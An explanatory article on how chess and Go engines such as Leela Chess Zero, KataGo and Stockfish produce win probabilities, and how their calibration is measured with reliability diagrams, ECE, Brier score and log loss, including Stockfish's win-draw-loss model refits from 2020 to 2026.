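# Calibration of game engines' win probabilities in self-play, human games and adversarial games

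## What an engine's win probability is

A game engine is a program that plays a board game and evaluates its positions. Several of the strongest engines for chess and Go express the evaluation as a probability, such as a 70% chance that the side to move will win. Two open-source examples are Leela Chess Zero (chess) and KataGo (Go), which learn to make these forecasts mainly from self-play, meaning games they play against themselves. Human players use the forecasts to find mistakes in their own games. The forecasts are calibrated if they match how often the side to move actually wins, so that it wins from about 70% of the positions where its chance is given as 70%.

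The chance of winning from a position depends on who is playing, so an engine's win probability can be checked only after the players are specified. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*, a post by the developers of Leela Chess Zero, contains a sample line of engine output with the figures 395, 324 and 281. These are thousandths, so the side to move has a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. The moves in the same line, a queen's pawn advance and the same advance in reply, fit the starting position of chess with White to play. Many chess players believe that the game is a draw with best play. If they are right, White's chance of winning from that position is zero between two perfect players. It is close to 100% when a grandmaster plays White against a beginner. Between two copies of Leela Chess Zero it may or may not be 39.5%, and somebody would have to play the games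 to find out.

### From a board position to a percentage

Both engines follow the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this design for chess, shogi and Go. A neural network takes a position as input and has two main outputs. Its policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move. Its value head forecasts the result of the game, in AlphaZero's case as a single number v between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). The raw estimate is the value head's unmodified forecast for a position.

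In serious play an engine adds a tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds it to the tree and includes its value in the running average of every position on the path. The number of simulations for one move is called the number of visits. Leela Chess Zero's users also speak of nodes, and the sample line above came from a very short search of 184 nodes.

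At every fork the search has to pick a branch. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule: follow the move c for which

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

is largest. V(c) is the average value found so far behind the move, P(c) its probability from the policy head, N(c) the visits it has had, and N the visits of all the candidate moves together. Suppose that move A has a policy probability of 0.8, an average value of 0.05 and 40 visits, while move B has 0.2, 0.00 and 5 visits. The formula gives A about 0.19 and B about 0.25, so the next visit goes to B, although B has done slightly worse so far. (KataGo's V also contains a reward for winning by more points, which the example leaves out.)

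The search estimate is the average over everything searched. With these visits it is 0.044 on the scale from −1 to +1, or a 52.2% chance of winning, whereas the estimate for move A alone is 52.5%. The visits to B lower the average slightly, even if the engine then plays A. Silver and colleagues defend averaging because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas a classical chess search would carry the biggest error up to the root. This is a reason to expect better moves, but it does not guarantee calibration, because training fits the value head to results, and the program computes the search estimate afterwards from the value head's outputs.

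### How training gives the number its meaning

AlphaZero starts with random weights and no knowledge beyond the rules. It plays against itself, running 800 search simulations per move. During training it picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts, and it adds noise to the policy at the root so that it also tries unlikely moves. The result of the game, z, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero labels the positions in the game with this result, from the perspective of the side to move. If White wins after 60 moves, a position from move 12 with White to play is labelled +1, whether or not White had the better position at the time.

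Then comes the fitting. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

over positions from many such games. The first term penalises the gap between forecast and result. The middle term pulls the policy p towards π, the distribution of visits in the search, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle goes on; for chess it took 44 million of them.

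The training labels in this procedure are game results, not probabilities, but the network's output comes to behave like a probability because the average penalty is smallest when the forecast matches the win frequency. Suppose that a kind of position leads to a win in a fraction q of games and a loss in the rest, and that the network has to give all of them the same forecast p. With results coded as 1 and 0, the average squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative is 2(p − q), so the error is smallest at p = q. KataGo's value head trains on a different penalty, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, but the average of that penalty is also smallest at p = q. For q = 2/3, the average is 0.637 at p = 2/3, compared with 0.693 for an overly cautious forecast of 0.5 and 0.838 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9.

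An ideally fitted value head would output the average result of the self-play games that pass through the position. A real one only approximates this average. Beyond the opening, hardly any position occurs twice, so the network has to generalise from similar positions. There is also less independent data than the number of positions suggests, since, as Wu points out, a whole game supplies only one independent result, a noisy win or loss.

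The players whose games make up the average are also unusual. KataGo trained on a moving window of recent positions, about 22 million by the end of a run that produced 241 million, so the labels came from the engine's latest versions rather than its early, weak ones. Those versions did not always play at full strength. In Wu's main run, the engine used a full search of 600 playouts (later 1,000) on a quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100 (later 200) on the rest. It also picked many opening moves at random from the policy. The target is therefore the chance of winning if the engine from that training period played both sides with that amount of search and randomness. The raw estimate uses no search, but it still forecasts the result when players that search finish the game.

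### The rules of Go, briefly

Much of the evidence on calibration comes from Go. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid that is usually 19 by 19. Black goes first, and stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone are its liberties, and connected stones of one colour form a group that shares them. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. It is dead if its owner cannot save it, even while it is still on the board.

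A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row normally end the game. Most Go programs use area scoring, which *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (2013) describes as the simplest method. Each side counts its stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Before scoring, human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo trained on a slightly modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which were written for computers and have no such step. Under these rules, a dead stone left uncaptured can cost the opponent the territory around it.

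White also receives komi, points that make up for moving second. Komi is usually 7.5, and the half point prevents ties. Handicap stones are extra black stones that a weaker player gets at the start.

### Three answers for one position

Under perfect play, where neither side ever errs, one colour must win from the empty Go board, because the half point in komi rules out a draw. No engine forecasts a certain win for either colour. In *Analyze mode win percentage doesn't start at 50% for even games?*, a thread on the Online Go forum, one participant explains that most engines slightly favour White but stay close to 50% because mistakes are practically certain on so large a board. An estimate of 50% is off by 50 percentage points as a statement about perfect play, whichever colour wins, but it may be exactly right as a forecast of self-play between two equal, fallible players.

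The chance can also differ against a particular opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman search settings. Amateurs beat this program. KataGo's chance from the empty board is therefore under 3% against the program, about one half against itself, and very high against those amateurs, a combination that no single scale of playing strength could produce.

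Go players argued over what the percentages mean well before that experiment. In August 2018, Bill Spight opened *On the accuracy of winrates*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, by claiming that the top programs' winrates are "not actually win rates of anything known". Spight wrote that a 60% estimate for White does not imply that White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games played out under any known conditions, so nobody can test the estimates against actual play.

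A participant, dfan, replied the same day that self-play supplies the conditions. In older programs the winrate was the share of crude simulated games won after a move. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, instead learned to forecast how often it would beat itself from the position. If such positions are won two thirds of the time, training pulls the output towards 1 in two thirds of cases and towards 0 in the rest, so it settles near 2/3. Spight called this theory plausible but said it needed a test. When pressed, dfan qualified his claim. He said he meant only that the training target is in units of games won against itself, and that this target moves as the engine improves. He did not mean that a forecast of 62.4% implies 624 wins in 1,000 games.

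dfan has the better of it on meaning, and Spight was right that a definition is no evidence of accuracy. Where Spight went wrong was in thinking the accuracy beyond testing. moha, another participant, described the obvious experiment: take a few million self-play games of Leela Zero, an open-source Go engine, sort the positions by forecast, and plot how often Black actually won at 50%, 51%, 52% and so on. The resulting graph, moha added, would hold for Leela Zero against itself and for no other pairing.

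In *This 'n' that*, KataGo's author, who posts as lightvector, wrote that a forecast is well calibrated only with respect to a population of players, and that engines' winrates are "obviously not" well calibrated with respect to humans. He also rejected Spight's wish for a margin of error around each percentage. If a weather station gives a 70% chance of rain, it either rains or it does not, and the 70% already expresses the uncertainty. There is no separate true percentage that the station could miss by a few points. One can still ask how far a forecast is from some other average, such as the share of games that humans win from the same position, but one has to specify which average.

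The choice of engine matters for the same reason. lightvector observed that stronger networks give more extreme winrates for a given lead, since strong players convert it into a win more reliably. Two engines may therefore give different win probabilities for the same position and both be calibrated, each for its own games.

### Draws and expected score

AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. Many chess games end in a draw, so AlphaZero instead estimates the average result, v, counting a draw as halfway between a win and a loss. Rescaling v to run from 0 to 1, as (v + 1)/2, gives the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Leela Chess Zero used this single number until July 2019. Its networks since then have had a WDL head, which gives separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

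The sample line at the start has an expected score of 0.395 + 0.324/2 = 0.557. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no chance of a loss has the same expected score but is much more likely to end in a draw. LCZero's post illustrates the difference with two drawn games from a 2020-era engine championship final. In one, the rival engine Stockfish showed an even 0.0 from move 22 on, while Leela Chess Zero kept the probability of a draw below one half until move 50. In the other, the WDL head indicated a near-certain draw from early on.

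An engine's expected score can therefore be well calibrated when its separate probabilities for a win, draw and loss are not. For example, if an engine gives each of a thousand positions a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, and the games from them end in 300 wins, 514 draws and 186 losses, the expected score of 0.557 matches the average result exactly, but the forecast of draws is far too low.

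### When the positions or the players change

A forecast learned from self-play depends on the positions and the players in the training games, and a test can change either. The training data are pairs of a position s and a result z. Their joint probability is P(s) · P(z | s), where P(s) is how often the position comes up and P(z | s) is how likely the result is from that position.

Covariate shift is a change in P(s). The test contains positions that were rare or absent in training, although the same players would finish them in the same way as before. A network that has generalised well may still forecast these positions correctly, but its output may also be wrong, because the training results never corrected it there. Wu therefore had KataGo play 5% of its training games with handicap stones, vary the komi, and try an alternative move in 2.5% of positions, so that the network would get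 experience of handicap games and of mistakes in human games "that would not occur in self-play".

Concept shift is a change in P(z | s). A given result becomes more or less likely from the same position, for example because weaker players finish the game. Calvin Clark, an amateur, compared himself with one of the world's best professionals in the 2018 thread: "A position that is won for Ke Jie is not necessarily won for me". Even a network that fits the self-play data perfectly is not protected, because the probabilities it learned are correct for different players. A mild form arises even when an engine goes from training to a match, because it stops playing the random moves used in training and usually searches more.

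Human games differ from self-play in both the players and the positions, and so do games against an opponent like the one that Wang and colleagues trained. A bad forecast in such a game is therefore not enough to tell which difference caused it. An experimenter can separate the two by changing one at a time. Having the engine finish positions from human games against itself changes only the positions, while having humans finish positions from self-play changes only the players.

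## How calibration is measured

In Spight's thread, moha proposed sorting self-play positions by forecast and counting Black's wins, which is most of a calibration test. For a full test, a tester chooses positions, records the engine's forecast for each, and decides who will play the games to the end. After the games, the tester groups positions with similar forecasts and compares each group's average forecast with its share of games won.

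Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition of perfect calibration for networks that sort images or texts into categories. Applied to a win forecast, it is

P(win | forecast = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test can check this condition exactly, because a forecast can take any value and few positions share the same one. Testers therefore group forecasts into ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7.

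The test positions should come from games that the engine did not train on. Guo and colleagues found that once an image network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training penalty further by becoming more confident, and that this confidence is often excessive on new images. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss, which measures the quality of the probabilities, got worse.

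Choosing the players takes as much care as choosing the positions. If a strong engine always plays White against a weak one, the results reflect the difference in strength as well as the positions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), an account of training a chess engine on limited hardware, describes matches that use each opening twice with colours reversed, which reduces a similar imbalance. It also measures play with and without search in separate matches.

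Calibration tests have to treat raw and search estimates separately, because one may be well calibrated when the other is not. The number of visits used for the forecast can also differ from the number the players use to finish the game. For example, a tester can compare a raw estimate with the results of games played at 800 visits per move. A figure for an engine's calibration means little unless both settings are known.

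### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of games won in each group against the group's average forecast. If the engine is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. If the side with a forecast of 80% wins only 75% of the time, the point lies below the diagonal and the engine is overconfident at that forecast.

The diagram does not show how many positions each point represents, and a point based on only a few can be badly misleading. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (2016) reports that in seven seasons of basketball, the home team was 18 points behind after five minutes exactly once, and it won, so the observed win rate is 100%. One remedy is to make the groups equal in size. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025) sort more than 100,000 chess positions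 by engine evaluation and divide them into blocks of 100.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Let group k contain n_k of the n positions, with average forecast p_k and share won w_k. Then

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |p_k − w_k|.

Here is an invented test of 1,000 Go positions, each from a different game:

| Forecast | Positions | Won | Share won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
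| 0.55 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.038. If the sample gains ten positions in which the engine gives one side a 99% chance of winning and that side loses every game, the last group has 180 wins from 210 positions. Its gap grows to about 0.133, but the ECE rises only to about 0.047. The gap on the ten new positions alone is 0.99. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, for uses where the worst case matters. It rises from 0.09 to about 0.133. It stays far below 0.99 because the ten positions share a group with 200 others on which the engine's predictions were much more accurate.

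An average can therefore hide rare, confident errors. To find them, the tester has to split the positions by some feature other than the forecast, such as a pattern of stones on the board, and that feature must be visible before the game ends. Selecting positions because the engine lost them proves nothing, since the original 200 already contain 20 losses, each of which also has a gap of 0.99.

The choice of groups also affects the ECE. If an engine is too cautious at 0.91 and too confident at 0.99, the errors can cancel in a single group from 0.9 to 1. Narrow groups avoid this but contain fewer games, so chance produces larger gaps. The ECE adds up absolute values, so these gaps never cancel between groups. Even a perfectly calibrated engine would on average have an ECE of about 0.015 in the 1,000-position test above, so the 0.038 should be compared with 0.015, not zero. *VOLTA* (2026),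 a paper on calibration in deep learning, mentions a measure that avoids groups, but grouped ECE remains the common choice.

### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and result. With y = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it is

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Log loss is the average penalty that KataGo's value head trains on:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

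The Brier score is lowest on average when each forecast equals the true chance of winning, but it does not measure calibration alone. A forecast of 0.5 for evenly balanced games is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) comes close to equating a low score with good calibration when it describes the Brier score as running from perfect calibration at 0 to complete miscalibration at 1.

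A formula that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) takes from Murphy (1973) makes the problem clear. With w for the overall share of games won,

Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − w_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(w_k − w)² + w(1 − w).

The equation is exact when all forecasts within a group are equal. The first sum measures miscalibration. The second sum, the resolution, is large when the groups' win rates differ a lot from the overall rate, that is, when the engine separates good positions from bad ones. The final term depends only on how often the side wins. For the original 1,000 positions, the three terms give 0.0026 − 0.0180 + 0.2100 = 0.1946, so miscalibration contributes just over 1% of the total.

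Suppose another program gives all of these positions a 70% chance. The side in question won 700 of the 1,000 games, so this program is perfectly calibrated on the test, with an ECE of zero. But it is useless for analysis because it doesn't distinguish between positions. The engine is less well calibrated but scores better, with a Brier score of 0.195 against the program's 0.210 and a log loss of 0.597 against 0.611.

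Comparing scores from different sets of positions is even riskier. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated medical forecasts with known true risks. Forecasts of osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of smoking scored worse, at 0.168. Osteoporosis was rare in the data, so most outcomes were easy to predict. Similarly, a chess or Go test set full of one-sided endgames will produce a low score even for a badly calibrated engine.

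Hoessly also compared forecasts that were all 0.1 too high with forecasts that were 0.1 too high or too low at random. On the same simulated cases, both had a median Brier score of 0.176. The score therefore does not distinguish a systematic bias from random errors of the same size, but a reliability diagram shows the bias.

In *ESTA*, Xenopoulos and Silva (2022) trained five kinds of model to forecast who would win a round of Counter-Strike, a team video game. They tested the models on seven maps, using log loss and an ECE with ten groups. A simple neural network had the lowest log loss on every map. A Set Transformer had the highest log loss on every map but the lowest ECE on three of them. The ECE differences were small, often about the size of the variation between training runs, but the results do not support using log loss as a substitute for a calibration test.

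Log loss is more useful than the Brier score for exposing confident mistakes. If the engine loses a game after forecasting a win with probability 0.99, the log loss for that forecast is 4.6, and at 0.9999 it is 9.2. The squared errors, which the Brier score averages, are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998. Adding the ten lost positions to the worked example, for a total of 1,010, raises the engine's log loss from 0.597 to 0.637, which puts it behind the program that always forecasts 70%, at 0.617. The engine still has the better Brier score, 0.202 against 0.213.

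### Testing win, draw and loss separately

A chess engine with a WDL head outputs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the simplest way to test them is to make a reliability diagram for each. In the earlier example, where all thousand positions have LCZero's sample forecast (39.5% win, 32.4% draw, 28.1% loss), the gaps are 0.095 for wins, 0.190 for draws and 0.095 for losses, although the expected score is exactly right.

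*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes full calibration from a weaker form, top-label calibration, which checks only the category to which the network gives the highest probability. In the example this is a win, so a top-label test would find the gap of 0.095 and miss the larger error on draws. Full calibration is even stricter than the three separate diagrams, because the results have to match for each combination of probabilities. An engine might be right on average about positions where it predicts a 40% chance of a win and still overestimate draws in sharp positions and underestimate them in quiet ones. Checking every combination requires many more groups and therefore many more games.

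Both scores can also be used for games with three possible results. Log loss uses the probability given to the result that occurred, so a draw after the sample forecast gives a log loss of −ln 0.324, or 1.13. For the Brier score, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives a version that adds up the squared errors for all categories. The same draw gives a Brier score of 0.395² + (0.324 − 1)² + 0.281² = 0.69. This version runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the ordinary Brier score for a game with only two results, so published figures are comparable only if they use the same version.

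### How many games a test needs

A Go game can supply 200 positions, but it has only one result. All the positions in which Black was the favourite count in the engine's favour if Black wins and against it if Black loses. Treating the 200 positions as separate observations therefore makes the error bars far too small. The Buffalo notes call their own chart, whose fitted curve looks almost perfect, a statistical "swiz" because it counts positions from the same game as independent.

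Survey statisticians have a formula for the effect, which *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (2026) applies to professional esports. If N observations from one cluster have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent observations. The paper estimates ρ at about 0.074 for rounds in the same half of a match, so 15 rounds are worth 7.3 independent ones and 30 rounds only 9.5. Positions from one game can be much more closely related. If they have the same forecast for the same player, their errors are identical, ρ is 1, and any number of them is worth one.

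In the worked example, 400 positions from 400 games with a true winning chance of 0.80 would give a win rate with a standard error of 0.02. The observed gap of 0.05 is 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. If the 400 positions came from 100 games, four from each, the standard error would be 0.04, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance.

The easiest solution is to use one position per game. Xenopoulos and Silva sampled one moment at random from each round, and *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes 30 million self-play records with unique positions, which DeepMind made to train AlphaGo's value network. But this discards useful data, since a single game may contribute forecasts of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 to three different groups. A tester who keeps all the positions can get error bars by resampling whole games. The tester draws games at random with replacement,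 takes all the positions from each, recalculates the ECE, and repeats this many times.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner tested this kind of resampling in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (2024), using a simplified simulation of American football in which they could calculate the true win probabilities. They trained models on 4,101 games of 56 plays each and constructed intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time. Resampling individual plays gave intervals that contained it only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, and also resampling the plays within those games raised it to 76%. Their task was harder than a calibration test, because they were estimating the error of a model that learned from the same games, whereas an engine's forecasts stay fixed. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to resample positions one at a time.

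Forecasts near 0 and 1 need the largest samples. An engine that gives 0.99 to 200 positions should lose about two of the games, and if the true chance is 0.98 it should lose about four, a difference too small to detect reliably with 200 games. The 20 losses in the worked example are informative only because the error is so large. Even with no losses, ruling out a losing chance above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent games, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A test of a few hundred games can therefore reveal a large error in a 99.9% forecast but can't confirm that the forecast is accurate.

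### Missing results and selected games

Engines often resign when their own forecast falls below a threshold, which saves time but biases the test of low forecasts. Suppose an engine resigns 1,000 games when its estimate is 0.03, and would have won 80 of them had it played on. The true rate is 0.08, so the engine was too pessimistic, but all 1,000 games are recorded as losses, which makes it look slightly too optimistic. Dropping the resigned games also biases the test, because the remaining low forecasts come only from games in which the estimate stayed above the threshold or recovered in time. Match organisers cause the same problem when they stop games early because the engines agree about who is winning. Testers can avoid it by turning off resignation and early stopping in at least a random sample of games, and using that sample to test the extreme forecasts.

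Choosing games by their result causes a similar bias. A perfectly calibrated engine that gives 0.80 to 1,000 positions will lose about 200 of the games. Someone who collects only those losses will have about 200 forecasts of 0.80 and no wins, and may conclude that the engine is severely overconfident. For this reason, collections of famous upsets and comebacks are unsuitable test sets, and a log loss calculated only over lost games is not enough to show that an engine is miscalibrated.

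Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show how far scoring forecasts only on cases selected by their outcomes can mislead. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast of a quantity with a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecast and 6.96 for the bad one. When they kept only the roughly 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

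Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping by forecast, as a reliability diagram does. A tester may also select positions by move number, opening or any other feature known at the time of the forecast, as long as every game with that feature stays in the sample, regardless of who won.

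## Evidence from engine-against-engine games

Every few months, the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that regularly wins engine championships, run an experiment close to the one moha proposed, using millions of games each time. Stockfish's evaluation is a score rather than a probability. A small neural network scores each position, and the search returns the score of the best line it can find against the best replies, without averaging over the tree. Chess programs traditionally expressed such scores in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the network's scores are much less closely tied to material, so since November 2022 the developers have defined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning. They use test games to find the internal score that corresponds to it.

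The games come from Fishtest, where the project tests proposed changes by playing new versions against the current one. Each side has 60 seconds for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move, which Fishtest's users call a long time control.

### Stockfish's win-draw-loss model

The model converts an internal score v into a chance of winning with a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1:

W(v) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v) / b))

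The parameter a is the score at which the side to move wins half the time, and b controls how gradually the win rate rises around that score. In Stockfish's source code from 2022, the chance of losing is W(−v), and the chance of a draw is 1 − W(v) − W(−v).

Both parameters change in the course of a game. Joost VandeVondele, who added the model in 2020, gave the reason in a note that Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) reproduces: a score of +1 is more likely to lead to a win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame. His version tracked the stage of the game by counting moves. The current one counts the material on the board, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, which makes 78 for the two full sets. Robert Nurnberg's update to the official repository of 1 September 2026, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*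 (2026), has these formulas, where m is the material count divided by 58:

a = −142.721m³ + 372.352m² − 340.711m + 415.235

b = 5.938m³ + 15.613m² − 30.578m + 69.639

Nurnberg fitted them to positions with counts from 17 to 78. The reference count of 58 is what remains when, for instance, both queens and one pawn on each side have gone. There a is 304 and b is 61. Stockfish displays v/a, so +1.00 corresponds to 50% at any count. At the reference count, the formulas give:

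| Displayed evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.500 |
| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.537 |
| +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.750 |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 0.962 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |

The win rate rises from almost 0% to almost 100% between evaluations of +0.50 and +1.50. The model also never gives both sides a substantial chance of winning from the same position, so it could not produce Leela Chess Zero's sample forecast of 39.5% for a win and 28.1% for a loss. When Stockfish plays itself at this time control, either side very rarely loses from an even position.

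### Fitting the curve to games

The Stockfish project publishes the scripts it uses to fit its model. According to the model's instructions, the first script reads finished games and counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and evaluation occurs. In one example, it counted 668,132 positions from drawn games at move 1, with all the pieces on the board and an evaluation of +0.35. A second script then chooses the coefficients of a and b. Since January 2024, it has chosen the coefficients that maximise the probability of the observed results, which amounts to minimising the log loss (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024).

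Nurnberg's fit of September 2026 used 109 million positions from 2.05 million games. With 53 positions per game, these are far from independent, but two million separate results keep sampling error small, and eight coefficients are too few to overfit them. The fit is still a weaker finding than its size suggests, because the developers chose the conversion that makes Stockfish's scores match its results. Agreement on average is therefore close to guaranteed for the versions that played the games. The fit leaves open whether a logistic curve has the right shape and whether all positions with the same score and material have similar chances.

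VandeVondele claimed in 2020 that the model's shape matched the data "rather closely", especially for win rates between 0.05 and 0.95. With the September 2026 formulas and the reference amount of material, this range covers only scores from about +0.41 to +1.59. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (2021) records a refit to 10 million games in June 2021, after which he called the fit "quite good". Neither note gives a calibration error, so it is hard to say how good the fit is, particularly for scores where the predicted result is nearly certain.

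At those extreme scores, the engine's evaluation can also determine the game result that is meant to test it. Alayan pointed out in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a 2020 thread on the forum TalkChess, that Fishtest stopped a game and recorded a win once the evaluation had stayed at 4.00 pawns for a few moves, although some of these games would have ended in a draw.

Another participant in the same thread noted that such a win rate depends on which features of a position the model uses and on the positions it was calculated from. Suppose half of the positions at +1.00 have locked pawns and are won 30% of the time, while the other half are open and are won 70% of the time. A model that gives all of them 50% is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its estimate is 20 percentage points too high in locked positions and therefore too high overall for a player who mostly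 reaches them.

### Refits from 2020 to 2026

VandeVondele tied Stockfish's +1.00 evaluation to a win rate because the old scale kept changing. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), he lists the internal score needed for a 50% chance of winning: 237 in June 2020, 240 in June 2021, 279 in April 2022 and 348 in July 2022. On the pawn scale Stockfish displayed at the time, a 50% chance of winning required an advantage of 1.13 in June 2020 and 1.67 in July 2022.

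The new definition keeps the displayed number steady only if the developers update the constant, which is the value of a at the reference point. They have done so repeatedly. The table omits some of these updates, so a row does not always start where the previous one ended.

| Refit | Games | Constant | Win rate at the old +1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3.4 million | 328 to 345 | 44% |
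| Later in 2024 | 2.5 million | 329 to 368 | 37% |
| March 2025 | 2.6 million | 372 to 377 | 48% |
| January 2026 | 3.1 million | 377 to 385 | 47% |
| September 2026 | 2.0 million | 385 to 304 | 79% |

The last column uses the formula for W(v) to estimate how often, under the new fit, the side to move wins from a position that the old constant would have displayed as +1.00. The first four figures use the March 2025 value of b, 71, and the last uses 61.

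Most of the changes are modest. The January 2024 refit drew on about 200 million positions, and the developers attributed the rise in the constant to a recent change in Stockfish's networks. The two refits recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) corrected errors of only two or three percentage points at +1.00.

The step from 329 to 368 is larger but harder to interpret, because the developers also changed the data. According to Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, they raised the minimum material count from 10 to 17 and kept only games played at 60+0.6 seconds between versions of nearly equal strength. Some of the shift may come from this selection of games.

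By far the largest error is the one that Nurnberg corrected in September 2026. For almost two weeks, development versions of Stockfish displayed +1.00, meaning a 50% chance of winning, for positions from which they won about 79% of their own games, an error of 29 percentage points. Nurnberg gives no cause, but the earliest version in his sample dates from half an hour after the developers adopted a new network. As Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) documents, the main aim of that change was to reduce the resources needed for training, and playing strength stayed almost the same. In 376,800 fast test games, the new version won 97,403 and lost 98,082. Most likely, the new network gave lower scores to the same advantages, rather than making Stockfish much better at winning.

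The shape of the curve barely changes once the constant is up to date. The ratio b/a was 0.188 in March 2025 and 0.199 in September 2026, so the win rate at a displayed +1.50 fell from 93.5% to 92.5%. Most of the drift is in the units of the internal score. Refitting removes it, but the next network can bring it back, so each new version's fit needs to be checked against new game results.

### Leela Chess Zero's training games

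Leela Chess Zero needs no such conversion, because its WDL head learns the probabilities of a win, draw and loss directly from game results. Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions for version 19, so agreement between the two engines about a position is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent programs.

When an engine learns directly from results, any distortion in the training games affects its forecasts. Like AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero plays some moves at random in training to reach a variety of positions. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how often it does so. The engine picks move c with a probability proportional to N(c)^(1/T), where N(c) is the number of times the search visited that move. If a search visits one move 700 times, a second 80 times and a third 20 times, the engine plays the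 second or third move 12.5% of the time at T = 1 and 1.4% of the time at T = 0.5.

If one of those moves is a blunder, it can change the result, and every earlier position then gets a misleading label. For example, suppose White would win 90% of the time from a position with its usual best moves. In one game out of five, a random move loses most of the advantage, and White wins only 30% of those games. The labels average 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A network that fits them perfectly is calibrated for the training games but underestimates White's chance of winning in a match by 12 percentage points. In an even position, random blunders by both sides cancel out in the expected score, but they turn draws into wins and losses, so the network learns to forecast too few draws.

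The developers have tried to correct both effects. In *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, a Leela Chess Zero developer who posts as Naphthalin mentions fine-tuning the temperature schedule, which sets T at each stage of the game. A typical schedule allows a lot of randomness in the opening, where variety is most useful, and much less later, when a blunder is more likely to decide the game. If this cuts the example's blunder rate from 20% to 5%, the average label rises to 0.87.

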